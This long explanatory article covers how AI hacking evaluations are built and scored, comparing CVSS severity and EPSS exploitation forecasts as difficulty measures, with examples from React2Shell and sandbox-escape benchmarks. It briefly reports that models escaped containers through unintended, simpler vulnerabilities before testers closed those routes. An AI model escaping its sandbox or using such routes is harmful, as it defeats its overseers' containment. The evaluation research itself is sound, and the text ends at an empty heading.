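# Calibrating AI hacking evaluations against real-world exploit difficulty

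## Why hacking tests need a measure of difficulty

In an AI hacking evaluation, an AI agent (a language model that can run commands and use software tools) tries to break into a computer system set up for the test. AI companies, government institutes and universities run these evaluations to find out how much a model could help an attacker or a defender. Some tasks come from capture-the-flag contests (CTFs), in which players prove a break-in by retrieving a secret string, the flag. Others recreate flaws found in real software, or place the agent in a cyber range, a simulated network where an attack takes many steps. In a sandbox-escape task, the agent tries to break out of the isolated environment it runs in.

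The result of a hacking test is usually the percentage of tasks solved, sometimes with a comparison to people. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the first public account by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) of trends in its model testing, describes AI systems as rapidly passing expert baselines. How much that matters depends on how hard the tasks were. A difficulty anchor is an outside measure of how hard a test task is, such as a severity score or the hours a human professional needs. There are several possible anchors, and they often disagree, partly because they measure different things at different points in the life of a vulnerability.

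### From a flaw to an attack

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone do what the designers meant to prevent. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, describes the usual sequence. A researcher discovers the flaw and reports it to the vendor, the vendor checks the report and develops a fix, the public learns of both, and users install the fix. Publication usually coincides with the software update, according to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Around the same time, the flaw's entry appears in the public CVE catalogue, which identifies each disclosed vulnerability by a CVE number.

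React2Shell, a flaw in React, a very popular library for building web applications, went through most of this in five days. According to React (2025), Lachlan Davidson reported on November 29 that an attacker with no account could run code on servers using certain React components. Security researchers at Meta confirmed the report the next day, and the React team had a fix by December 1. On December 3 the team released the fix and disclosed the flaw as CVE-2025-55182.

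Attackers then needed working code. A proof of concept is an input or program showing that a vulnerability is real, often only by crashing the software. An exploit uses the vulnerability to gain something the attacker should not have, such as control of the program. Practitioners use "proof of concept" for both, and after the React disclosure they also used it for code that was neither. Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, warned that many supposed proofs of concept worked only if a site's developer had deliberately exposed dangerous functions to visitors. A genuine one began circulating about 30 hours after disclosure. The security company Rapid7 tested it on December 4 and confirmed that it was a working exploit (Rapid7, *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, 2025). By the next day, a version existed for Metasploit, a widely used attack toolkit, and CISA had listed the flaw as one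 that attackers were using. Rapid7's decoy servers later recorded attackers reusing the technique from the public code with their own malicious payloads.

Attackers do not always wait for public exploit code. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports scanning and exploitation attempts within hours of the disclosure, well before anyone had verified a public exploit. Attempts do not always succeed, and much of the code circulating that day did not work. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from the Japanese incident response centre JPCERT/CC, describes a case in which several attackers used the flaw within a short period, causing several incidents at once.

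A flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, had a much messier history. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer repairing something else in 2024 noticed the first signs of a memory-handling problem. The team could imagine an exploit but found no concrete way to build one, and work on a fix stalled repeatedly. The security firm Calif began an audit on July 30, 2026, and on August 11 one of its researchers reported a way to run code on PHP servers remotely. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day. The patches came out on October 21, a day after the CVE numbers had leaked. Exploitation attempts had already begun on October 17, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026). CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* treats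 the publication of an exploit and the first observed attacks as separate events because the stages can come in almost any order.

A test builder picks one moment in this history. In a one-day task, the testers tell the agent about a vulnerability that has already been disclosed, while in a zero-day task they don't tell it about any. The flaw in a zero-day task may be previously unknown, but often it has been public for years and the testers are only withholding it from the agent.

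### What a test consists of

Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* lists four parts that recur in hacking evaluations: a target, a set of inputs, tools and a grader. The target is the vulnerable program or network, which runs in isolation. The inputs largely set the difficulty. In hard versions of a task, the agent receives only the vulnerable code. Testers can make the task easier by adding a description of the flaw, the patch that fixed it, a record of the crash or a proof of concept.

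The grader is usually an automatic check on the outcome, such as whether the agent submitted the right flag or crashed the vulnerable version of the program. This check is objective and takes few resources, but it is coarse. Yan points out that a model can score zero on taking control of a program either because it never found the bug or because it found and triggered the bug but failed to build an exploit.

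An agent's score on a hacking test can depend heavily on its harness as well as its model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the harness as the software that lets a model act, by passing it inputs and carrying out its tool calls, and notes that any test of an agent tests the model and harness together. In results that Yan summarizes, Claude Sonnet 4 captured critical assets in 3 of 40 simulated networks with one harness and in 37 of 40 with another, so attributing the first result to the model alone would badly underrate the model.

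Testers also limit how long the agent may work. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a cyber-range benchmark, has a fairly typical set-up. It gave each agent, such as GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex harness, the same standard attack tools. Agents could take up to 150 steps on tasks about breaking into a web application and 500 on tasks about moving through the internal network, with a two-hour limit on every task.

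Other testers set a token budget, a cap on the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) a model may read and write in one attempt. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate on its cyber tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that about 8% of those tasks were solved only when the budget exceeded 10 million tokens, and some needed 50 million. AISI also found that agents need more computation for tasks that take humans longer. A small budget therefore causes failures on the hard tasks first, and a reader who does not know the budget may mistake these failures for a limit of the model.

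Even the hardware affects a model's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that scores on a benchmark of general computing tasks differed by 6 percentage points between the least and most generous allocations of computing resources, with the same model and the same tasks.

Finally, an agent's results vary between runs, so testers repeat each task and have to decide how to score the repeats. The convention pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, while the stricter pass^k requires all k to succeed. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. Over three attempts, it has about a 42% chance of succeeding every time (0.75³) and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.25³). An evaluation could report either number. The higher one is more relevant for an attacker who can retry unnoticed,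 but a single failure may be enough to alert a defended network.

### Why a percentage needs a scale

Suppose all of that is fixed, and a model solves six tasks out of ten. In one version of the test, the six are exercises from a beginners' course and the other four would take a professional an afternoon. In another version, even the easiest task would take a professional a week. The model scores 60% on both. If the designers of the first version then add ten more beginners' exercises and the model solves them all, its score rises to 80%, although its ability hasn't changed.

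Yan's survey covers three benchmarks on which the best model's main result was almost identical. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of 40 contest problems. Claude Sonnet 4, a later model, scored 17.9% on CyberGym, where the agent has to trigger a real bug from a description. Claude Mythos, which is far stronger than either, built working exploits for 157 of the 898 vulnerabilities in ExploitGym, or 17.5%. A reader who saw only these percentages could not tell that the three models differ in hacking ability.

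A common scale would fix this, but the benchmarks do not share one. Cybench records each task's first solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve it in the original contest. NYU CTF Bench, another collection of contest problems, uses points from 1 to 500 that the contest's authors assigned. There is no conversion between the two measures.

A score is much more informative when tasks are placed on a scale of difficulty. In Cybench, the first human team to solve a task took between 2 minutes and 25 hours, depending on the task, and no agent in those early results solved one that had taken the team more than 11 minutes. Unlike the 17.5% score, this limit describes what the models of the time could do. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for dangerous hacking skills, wants to describe models this way across all sources of tasks. In *Introducing SOLVE*, it says it aims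 to be able to report that an AI reliably solves level 3 challenges, struggles at level 5 and fails at level 7.

### Four quantities that people confuse

The numbers that security teams already use are a poor scale for task difficulty because they measure other things. Severity is how much damage a vulnerability allows, and likelihood is the chance that attackers will use it. Exploit effort is the work of turning the flaw into a working exploit. Task difficulty is the work left for the agent after the testers have decided what to give it and what counts as success.

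React2Shell has published numbers for severity and likelihood, but neither measures the work needed to exploit it. React gave it 10.0, the maximum, on the severity scale CVSS. Intruder's *CVE-2025-55182* reproduces an April 2026 reading of 66.27% on EPSS, a forecast of exploitation within the next 30 days. The 30 hours that passed before a genuine public exploit appeared seem closer to a measure of work, but they are only elapsed time, with no record of how many people were trying or how hard. Davidson presumably had working code before those 30 hours began.

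The PHP flaw is worse in this respect, because its exploit took two years counting from the first suspicion but twelve days counting from the start of Calif's audit. The longer figure mostly reflects inattention, since The PHP Foundation writes that other problems with a clearer impact had taken priority. Both flaws were critical, so their severity would not have shown how different their histories were.

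A vulnerability has no difficulty rating of its own, because tasks built on the same CVE can be easier or harder. Irregular gives the example of Heartbleed, a famous flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library. Before rating it, a judge would have to know what information the solver receives, which application is under attack, and whether the goal is to leak data or take control. A 2014 contest specified all of this by running a vulnerable web server with the flag loaded into its memory, so that task can be rated. Source code or a hint would make it easier. In other tasks, compiler protections make the work harder, and so does a target program with few privileges, since the attacker then has to gain more.

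### What a good anchor has to do

A difficulty measure should order tasks so that an agent that solves tasks at one level can usually solve those below it. No measure does this perfectly. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) warns that a model that solves a task with a first solve time of 40 minutes will not necessarily solve every task with a shorter one. The paper still uses a difficulty measure because it needs one to turn benchmark scores into estimates of risk.

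Human difficulty is a poor predictor of which particular task an agent will fail, because people and agents find different things hard. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compared the two on the same contest problems. On one logic problem, 44% of human teams succeeded, compared with about 92% of agents. On a cryptography problem, 51% of human teams and 75% of agents succeeded. Agents did best where they could write a program and run it. They had much more trouble with reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does and often involves long sessions with several tools. A measure of human difficulty is still needed to test claims that a model performs at "expert level", since those are claims about what people find hard.

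The anchor also has to cover the range of ability being tested. The longest task in AISI's narrow cyber suite takes a human 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the suite's longest tasks, so AISI could put only a very loose upper bound on their ability. A test is saturated when models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Leading models have saturated several hacking benchmarks, and *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) already described its basic CTF tasks as nearly saturated.

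Testers constantly need new tasks, so an anchor soon goes out of date if they cannot obtain it for those tasks. A first solve time requires a contest with enough good teams. A judge's rating is easier to get, but Irregular concedes that the judge must know the bugs and the intended solution closely. A judge therefore cannot rate how hard it is to find a flaw that nobody has found yet, which is the case people worry about most.

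Last, the anchor should stay valid as models improve and the world changes. The React flaw was harder to exploit on the morning of December 3 than two days later, when anyone could download an exploit. A task built from it today may be contaminated, meaning that the answer, or code close to it, was in the model's training data or can be found by searching, which inflates the score. Contest times can also drift, because a team that uses an AI assistant no longer sets a purely human time. Irregular also acknowledges that difficulty for humans and for models may diverge significantly in future.

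The candidate measures fall short of these requirements in different ways. CVSS scores are the easiest to obtain because they come with a vulnerability's public record, but they rate severity rather than difficulty. EPSS forecasts how likely attackers are to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. Development times and prices of real exploits most closely reflect the work of actual attackers, but only some are published. Timing human experts on the test tasks also gives a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks the model completes at a given success rate. Expert ratings, such as Irregular's SOLVE, rely on a specialist who studies the solution and judges how hard each part would be to find.

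## CVSS severity scores as a measure of difficulty

Most CVE entries come with a severity score from 0 to 10, so anyone building a hacking test from real vulnerabilities can copy it. The scores follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which belongs to FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security incident response teams. FIRST released version 4.0 in November 2023, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) now displays its scores. Version 3.1 has mattered more for AI testing so far, because CVE-Bench, a benchmark of real web vulnerabilities, used it to choose its tasks.

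A full CVSS score has three parts. The base score covers the flaw itself. Temporal metrics adjust it as exploits and fixes appear, and environmental metrics adapt it to one organisation's systems. Publishers usually give only the base score.

### How a base score is calculated

To score a vulnerability, an analyst answers eight multiple-choice questions. Four concern the attack: how close the attacker has to be (anywhere on the network, or at the keyboard), how complex the attack is, what privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and whether another person has to act, for example by opening a file. Three concern damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system. The remaining question, scope, is whether the damage extends beyond the security boundary around the vulnerable component.

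Each answer has a fixed numerical weight. The four attack weights multiply to give the exploitability sub-score:

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

The damage weights for confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) give the impact sub-score. When the damage stays inside the boundary, the formula is:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

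The base score is the sum of the two, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place.

An attacker can use some flaws over a network, with no account and no help from a victim, to cause the most serious level of all three kinds of damage. For these flaws, each kind of damage has a weight of 0.56, so impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.87. If attack complexity is low (0.77), exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. Impact and exploitability add up to 9.76, which rounds up to a base score of 9.8. If attack complexity is high (0.44), exploitability drops to 2.22 and the base score to 8.1.

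CVSS gives a vulnerability a higher severity score if it is easier to attack, other things being equal. A claim that a model "exploits critical vulnerabilities" therefore suggests, if anything, that it exploits the easier ones.

Inverting the scale doesn't fix this, because damage affects the score more than ease of attack does. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* works through the score of CVE-2023-30063, which has the same answers to the four attack questions as the 9.8 example but affects only confidentiality. Its impact is about 3.6, and its base score is 7.5. That is lower than the high-complexity flaw's 8.1, although the attack gets the easiest rating CVSS allows.

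Scope causes a similar problem for sandbox escapes. FIRST names a sandbox as an example of a security boundary, so an escape can count as a change of scope. Changing only the scope metric raises the 9.8 flaw's score to 10.0. The increase reflects what the attacker can now reach, regardless of how hard the escape was.

FIRST's working group also based the weights on judgments of severity, not on measurements of anyone's work. It assigned real vulnerabilities to severity groups, then adjusted the formula with help from the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche until the scores roughly matched. The eight questions allow 2,592 combinations of answers but at most 101 different scores, so very different flaws share a score. FIRST also accepts a deviation of half a point, so a combination that the group considered "high" (officially 7.0 to 8.9) may score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3.

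### What "attack complexity" covers

Of the CVSS metrics, attack complexity sounds the closest to a measure of difficulty. In version 3.1 it is either low or high. High means success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, so the attacker must invest "some measurable amount of effort" before expecting the attack to work.

That wording comes close to a measure of labour, but FIRST's other instructions exclude most of that labour. Scorers assume that the attacker has already found the flaw and knows the target's general configuration and default defences. If an attack succeeds every time, they rate its complexity as low, whatever knowledge or skill it requires. An exploit that took a specialist three months to write and then never fails would get the same rating as one written in an afternoon. The score also omits the work of finding the flaw, which may be the largest part of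 a zero-day task.

The metric has also changed between versions. According to CERT/CC's *Attack Complexity*, version 2.0 had three levels, including a medium one for "somewhat specialized" conditions. Version 3 reduced them to two.

A separate temporal metric, exploit code maturity, records whether somebody has already written an exploit. It multiplies the base score by 0.91 when no exploit code exists, and by 1 when an exploit works in every situation or spreads automatically. With the other temporal metrics left at their defaults, a 9.8 flaw that nobody has managed to exploit still scores 9.0, even though a working exploit could save an attacker months of work.

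FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) splits the earlier attack complexity metric in two. Attack complexity now covers only obstacles built to stop attackers, such as randomised memory layouts or secrets the attacker must obtain separately for each target. A new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions that hinder an attack but weren't designed to. One example is a race condition, where the attack works only if two events happen in the right order, and the attacker may have to try many times. FIRST adds that attack complexity "does not relate to the amount of time or attempts" an attacker needs.

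The new definition is more useful to a test builder, since getting past memory defences can be a large part of exploit writing. But it still allows only a yes-or-no answer, so a defence with a well-known bypass counts the same as one that nobody knows how to defeat without finding a second flaw. FIRST's scoring method also recombines complexity and requirements, separating attacks that face neither kind of obstacle from those that face at least one. Facing both changes the score only slightly more.

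FIRST built version 4.0 without a weighted formula like the one above. It sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups, asked experts to compare them, and used the comparisons to rank the groups. This is arguably a better way to build a scale, but the experts were judging severity, not how long an exploit would take to write.

Exploit maturity, which replaced exploit code maturity, has three main values: attacked, proof of concept and unreported. The organisation using the score has to choose the value from its own threat information. If it doesn't, the calculation assumes the worst case, "attacked". Failed attempts also count as attacks, so React2Shell would have qualified as "attacked" within hours, before anyone had verified a public exploit. An evaluator who took "attacked" to mean that a working exploit was available would have been wrong for most of the following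 day.

### The case for using it anyway

A test builder can use CVSS scores without recruiting anyone to attempt or judge the tasks. FIRST requires publishers to provide the analyst's answers to the scoring questions along with the score, so readers can see how it was reached. The same questions apply to web applications, operating systems and hardware. A base score also doesn't drift the way contest times can, and the people who assigned it usually had no stake in how well a model would do.

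Severity is also a sensible filter for choosing which flaws to include in a benchmark, because flaws that could do real damage are more relevant to policy than trivial ones, even if nobody knows how hard either kind is to exploit.

An evaluator could measure difficulty with only the exploitability sub-score of CVSS, where low values mean hard, and ignore the half that rates damage. This avoids the problem with CVE-2023-30063. But three of the sub-score's four factors describe obstacles that testers often remove. A flaw that needs a victim's cooperation scores lower, but in CVE-Bench, software plays the victim when an attack needs one. A flaw that requires local access also scores lower, because fewer attackers are in a position to use it, but in a typical sandbox-escape test the agent has local access from the start. The remaining factor is attack complexity, which has only two possible values.

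### Severity scores in two benchmarks

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 tasks built from flaws published between May 1 and June 14, 2024, in open-source web applications. It includes only CVEs with a CVSS version 3.1 base score of at least 9.0, the threshold for "critical". The paper correctly describes that rating as a sign of high exploitability as well as severe impact, so the rating isn't a sign that a flaw is difficult to exploit.

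The benchmark's CVSS scores all lie within one point of each other, on a scale where FIRST tolerates deviations of half a point. The published distribution covers 39 of the 40 CVEs. Of these, 21 score above 9.6 and up to 9.8, and 12 score above 9.0 and up to 9.2.

The threshold also removes nearly every flaw with high attack complexity under CVSS. In the version 3.1 formula, such a flaw cannot score more than 9.0, even if every other metric has its most severe value. Only one CVE in the published distribution scores exactly 9.0, so the other 38 must all have low attack complexity. Zhu and colleagues also excluded flaws they could not reproduce, which probably removed some of the harder ones. Both choices are reasonable for a benchmark of serious, testable vulnerabilities, but they make a critical rating a poor measure of difficulty.

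Setting up the vulnerable application and reproducing the exploit typically took between 5 and 24 person-hours per CVE, a nearly fivefold range, while the severity scores differed by a few tenths. The hours are also an imperfect measure of exploit difficulty, because they include installing software and because the team could start from a published proof of concept for some flaws. The best agents exploited up to 13% of the vulnerabilities when given a description and five attempts, but the severity scores don't help determine whether those were the easiest 13%.

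A second benchmark allows a direct but very small comparison between severity scores and human judgement. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) presents SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks in which an agent tries to break out of a container, a common way of isolating software. Security experts rated each task from 1 to 5 according to how long a professional would need. The paper's reference list also gives a severity score for three of the CVEs involved.

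| CVE | Published severity | Expert difficulty rating | Estimated time for a professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-1002101 | 5.5 | 4 of 5 | 30–60 minutes |
| CVE-2022-0492 | 7.8 | 3 of 5 | 30–60 minutes |
| CVE-2022-0811 | 8.8 | 5 of 5 | 1–2 hours |

The experts chose the second CVE as the easiest of the three, but its severity score falls between the other two. In these three cases, then, difficulty neither rises nor falls consistently with severity. Three cases are too few to establish how severity and difficulty relate in general.

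Tenable's *CVE-2019-1002101* (2019) lists the ratings behind the vulnerability's low score of 5.5, which include low attack complexity, a required user action, and damage to integrity alone. If the damage had been total, the same attack would have scored 7.8, the same as CVE-2022-0492. CVSS therefore assigns low attack complexity to a task that experts placed near the top of their scale, and damage accounts for most of the gap between its score and the next one up.

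The other limitation is that many tasks have no published severity score. Eight of the 18 tasks involve no CVE, mostly because the weakness is a badly configured container or an excessive permission. Most contest problems also lack a score, because they use vulnerable programs written for the contest.

### Whether scorers agree

Ubuntu's *CVE-2019-1002101* (2019) gives that flaw a score of 6.4, compared with 5.5 in the table. Red Hat's *CVE-2022-0811* lists a score of 8.8 from both Red Hat and NVD, but warns that scores for open-source components may legitimately differ because they depend on the version and on how each vendor builds the software.

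NVD has measured some of this disagreement by having its analysts check samples of the scores that other organisations submit, comparing all eight answers for each CVE. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Trend Micro, Inc* (2025), the analysts agreed with the security company on 183 of 232 answers, or 78.9%. Agreement was similar, at 79.7%, in *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Snyk* (2022), about another security company. The lowest agreement was 61.9%, in *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB* (2022), about a vulnerability database, and the highest was 97.5%, in *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Mend* (2022), about a company that checks open-source code.

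Each CVSS base score depends on eight answers, so an agreement rate near 80% per answer still leaves more than one disagreement per CVE on average. The Trend Micro sample contained 49 disagreements across 29 CVEs. In one, the company judged that the attacker needed low-level privileges and the NVD analyst judged that the attacker needed none, which moves the base score by about half a point.

Other disagreements were about damage. For one Snyk entry, the two sides agreed on the attack and its scope but differed on all three kinds of impact. The analyst said they chose "high" for confidentiality damage because the entry listed no limiting factors. The analyst seems to have been following a rule for missing information more than disputing the flaw itself, and a company that knew more might reasonably have chosen "low".

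These samples are small, at most 40 CVEs each, and three of the four date from 2022. They also compare organisations that may have had different information, so they don't show how much two equally informed analysts would differ. Still, they show that a half-point difference between two tasks may come from who scored them.

A high base score also does not predict attacks. *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), notes that version 3.1 made explicit that CVSS measures severity and that organisations should not use it alone to assess risk. The base score is meant to stay constant over time, so it does not change when attackers start using a flaw. React2Shell's base score was 10.0 both before and after a working exploit became public.

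### Why a bare CVE has no difficulty

A CVE has no difficulty until somebody specifies the target, the information available to the solver and the goal, so more consistent scoring would not solve the problem behind Irregular's Heartbleed example. For the same reason, SOLVE rates only complete challenges. A flaw in 50,000 lines of code makes a harder challenge than the same kind of flaw in 50 lines, and exploiting several vulnerabilities in sequence is harder than exploiting any one of them alone.

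CVSS deliberately leaves out much of this context. If a flaw is exploitable only in a certain configuration, FIRST tells scorers to assume that configuration. Defences specific to one target belong in the environmental metrics, which publishers rarely fill in because they can't know every customer's network. This is reasonable for a score shared by thousands of organisations, but an agent in a test task has to deal with one particular configuration and set of defences.

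Results from SandboxEscapeBench support Irregular's view of the role of information. Marchand and colleagues gave two models the same tasks with and without a hint that revealed the vulnerability, so the severity scores were identical in both conditions. With the hint, Claude Opus 4.5 roughly doubled its success rate on the hard tasks. The hint helped GPT-5 at small token budgets but made little difference at larger ones.

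A CVE could have a difficulty under agreed standard conditions, much as CVSS assumes a reasonable worst case when it rates damage. But somebody would have to choose those conditions, including whether the solver sees the source code and whether causing a crash counts as success. Those choices would turn the CVE into a task, which is what Irregular asks for.

A model may solve even a fully specified task without exploiting the CVE that the task is meant to test. While developing SandboxEscapeBench, Marchand and colleagues found that models had solved two of the tasks through a different vulnerability in the same system, which in one case was much simpler to exploit. They closed off these routes. Otherwise, the severity scores for those tasks would have described vulnerabilities that the models did not use.

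## EPSS exploitation forecasts as a measure of difficulty

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) also comes from FIRST, the organisation behind CVSS. An EPSS score is the estimated probability that somebody will try to exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. A statistical model recalculates the scores daily for every published CVE, and anyone can download them for free. A test builder can find an EPSS score as easily as a severity score, but again only if the task uses a published CVE.

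### What the model predicts

EPSS predicts exploitation activity, which FIRST's *The EPSS Model* defines as evidence that somebody tried to exploit a vulnerability, whether or not the attempt worked. Version 3 of the model, described in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023), counted an attempt even if the targeted machine did not have the vulnerability, so a malicious request sent to a million servers would count even if none of them ran the affected software.

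The exploitation data for EPSS version 3 came from four organisations with worldwide networks of intrusion detectors and decoy systems. Between July 2016 and December 2022, these sensors recorded 6.4 million observations, each a CVE and a day on which somebody tried to exploit it. Only 12,243 CVEs, or 6.4% of those published, appeared in the data.

The model learned which properties of a CVE are associated with attacks. Version 3 used 1,477 of them, including words in the CVE's description, the type of weakness, its age, mentions on Twitter and the answers to the CVSS questions. More than a thousand record which vendor's product is affected. Jacobs and colleagues included these because they suspected that vendors with more market share are attacked more. Three others record whether exploit code is public on Exploit-DB, on GitHub or in Metasploit. As a group, these three contributed most to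 the scores, although the most influential single property was the number of references in the CVE's entry. None of the properties measures the time or skill it took to write an exploit.

### How well it predicts

To evaluate EPSS, FIRST trains the model on older data and compares its forecasts with later attacks. It reports efficiency (the share of flagged CVEs that attackers went on to target) and coverage (the share of targeted CVEs that the model had flagged). In one FIRST example, 139,473 CVEs had a CVSS version 3 score on October 1, 2023, and attackers targeted 3,852 of them in the next 30 days.

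| Rule for flagging a CVE | CVEs flagged | Flagged and targeted | Efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 80,024 | 3,166 | 4.0% | 82.2% |
| EPSS score of 10% or more | 3,735 | 2,435 | 65.2% | 63.2% |

EPSS missed more of the targeted CVEs than the CVSS rule did, but it flagged less than a twentieth as many.

The forecasts should also be calibrated, meaning that attackers target about 10% of the CVEs with a forecast of 10%. Jacobs and colleagues found that version 3's forecasts matched the observed frequencies closely. Its Brier score, a measure of forecasting error where 0 is perfect, was 0.016. A low score is easier to achieve when attackers target few CVEs. They targeted only about 4% that month, so a forecast of 4% for every CVE would have scored about 0.04.

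Version 4 followed in March 2025. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that it added evidence from malware and from detectors on individual computers, and that the model's sources now recorded attempts against about 12,000 CVEs a month. Version 5, the current version, dates from June 15, 2026. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, published by Empirical Security, which develops the model, lists improvements to the methods for ranking CVEs, the calibration and the classifier that recognises published exploit code. On the same data from May 2026, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633, on a scale where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1. These changes make EPSS better at predicting attacks but don't bring it closer to measuring difficulty.

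### Reading a score and its percentile

FIRST publishes a percentile with each EPSS score. *Probability, Percentiles, and Binning* (Romanosky and Jacobs) uses the example of a CVE with a score of 10%. If the model is well calibrated, attackers will target about one in ten of the CVEs with that score in the next 30 days. In the March 2022 data, a score of 10% was at about the 88th percentile, so about 88% of CVEs scored lower. A 10% chance of attack is low in absolute terms but high compared with other CVEs, because attackers ignore most vulnerabilities.

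An EPSS score of 10% doesn't mean that 10% of attackers would succeed, or that an AI agent would have a 10% chance of success. The EPSS percentile isn't a difficulty ranking either, and it depends on which CVEs are compared. A CVE at the 88th percentile of the whole catalogue could be near the bottom of a benchmark of famous vulnerabilities.

### Why likelihood is not difficulty

A flaw in a popular product that takes a specialist three months to exploit can still get a high EPSS score, because the exploit works on many targets and other attackers can copy it once it is public, without repeating the work. A flaw in a program with fifty users might take ten minutes to exploit and get a score near zero because nobody bothers to attack it.

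In *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026) compared scoring systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power-grid network that attackers hit in 2015. They attribute the very low EPSS scores of vulnerabilities in industrial devices, such as those in power substations, to the difficulty of making money from such attacks. This explanation concerns attackers' motives, and it would apply even if the devices were trivial to break into.

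Low scores can also come from gaps in the sensors' coverage. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that their sensors mostly detect attacks over a network, and only attacks for which somebody has written a detection rule. Network sensors would rarely detect a sandbox escape, because it happens inside a machine where the attacker can already run code. The detectors that version 4 added on individual computers may help.

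An EPSS score can also change a lot while the vulnerability stays the same. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) traced CVE-2025-68613, whose score rose from 3.5% a week after publication to 63.8% about three weeks later. Writing an exploit from scratch did not become easier in those weeks, so the rise does not reflect a change in that difficulty. Attackers may have had less work to do, however, if somebody published an exploit. A benchmark that quotes EPSS scores therefore has to give their date, and also the model version, since a model update alone can change a score.

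### Scores before confirmed exploitation

CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) is a common check on EPSS. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) reports that CISA started it in November 2021 and that US federal civilian agencies must fix each listed flaw by a due date. The security blogger myseq gives the three conditions for entry: a CVE number, clear evidence of active exploitation, and an available patch or other mitigation. The catalogue does not rank its entries, so it can't serve as a difficulty scale.

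EPSS gave little warning of many of these entries. In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) looked up monthly EPSS scores for all 1,226 CVEs then in the catalogue. Only 19.9% had ever scored 50% or higher before CISA listed them, and 22.4% had no score before listing. Missing scores were still a problem in 2025, when only about 83% of the 245 additions had a score when CISA added them, according to SCADA StrangeLove's *EPSS, KEV, and the Joy of Predicting the Past* (2025).

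Koscinski and colleagues' threshold of 50% is a harsh test, since a CVE with a score of 10% ranks above most others. Monthly readings can also miss a score that rises just before the CVE enters the catalogue. And there is often little time to make a forecast. Among the CVEs that Martinuz and Ceravolo studied from March 17 to December 31, 2025, 92 were in the catalogue 30 days after publication, and another 40 entered over the next 180 days.

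Martinuz and Ceravolo compared EPSS with CVSS on those 40 CVEs. They took both scores as they stood 30 days after publication and selected the top 5% of CVEs by each. The EPSS list contained 16 of the 40 and the CVSS list 5. So many CVEs tied at a CVSS score of 9.8 that publication date decided most of the places on that list, but no tie-break could have raised its total above 9. For CVEs from the first quarter of 2026, the CVSS list contained 4 of 11 and the EPSS list 3, and a different tie-break could have reversed that order. Both periods came before EPSS version 5.

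ReversingLabs' *EPSS is not foolproof* describes a study by Rianna Parla at Purdue University, who concluded that EPSS is more a trailing indicator than a prediction. If so, a high score partly reflects exploits that attackers already have, and an evaluator who took it to mean that a task is easy would be confusing how hard it is to use an exploit with how hard it is to write one.

### How much EPSS and CVSS disagree

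Koscinski and colleagues also compared four scoring systems on 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. Besides EPSS and CVSS, they used a decision tree that recommends how urgently to act and an academic index of exploitability. Only five vulnerabilities appeared in the top 100 of all four systems. When the researchers sorted the scores into ten equal bands, EPSS and CVSS agreed no more often than chance would predict.

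Sorting scores into bands exaggerates the disagreement between EPSS and CVSS. Nearly all EPSS scores fall in the lowest band, below 10%, while CVSS scores spread over the upper ones, so the two would rarely share a band even if they ranked the vulnerabilities in the same order. When Koscinski and colleagues compared the rankings, they found a weak to moderate correlation. Some correlation is expected because EPSS uses the CVSS answers as inputs.

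Martinuz and Ceravolo's two lists each contained 1,919 CVEs from 2025, but only 268 were on both. A benchmark builder who picked "the top 5%" would therefore get a mostly different set of tasks depending on the score. EPSS measures likelihood and CVSS measures severity, so their disagreement is no evidence about which is closer to difficulty. Finding that out requires comparing the scores with actual attempts at exploitation.

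### FORGE: both scores against AI agents

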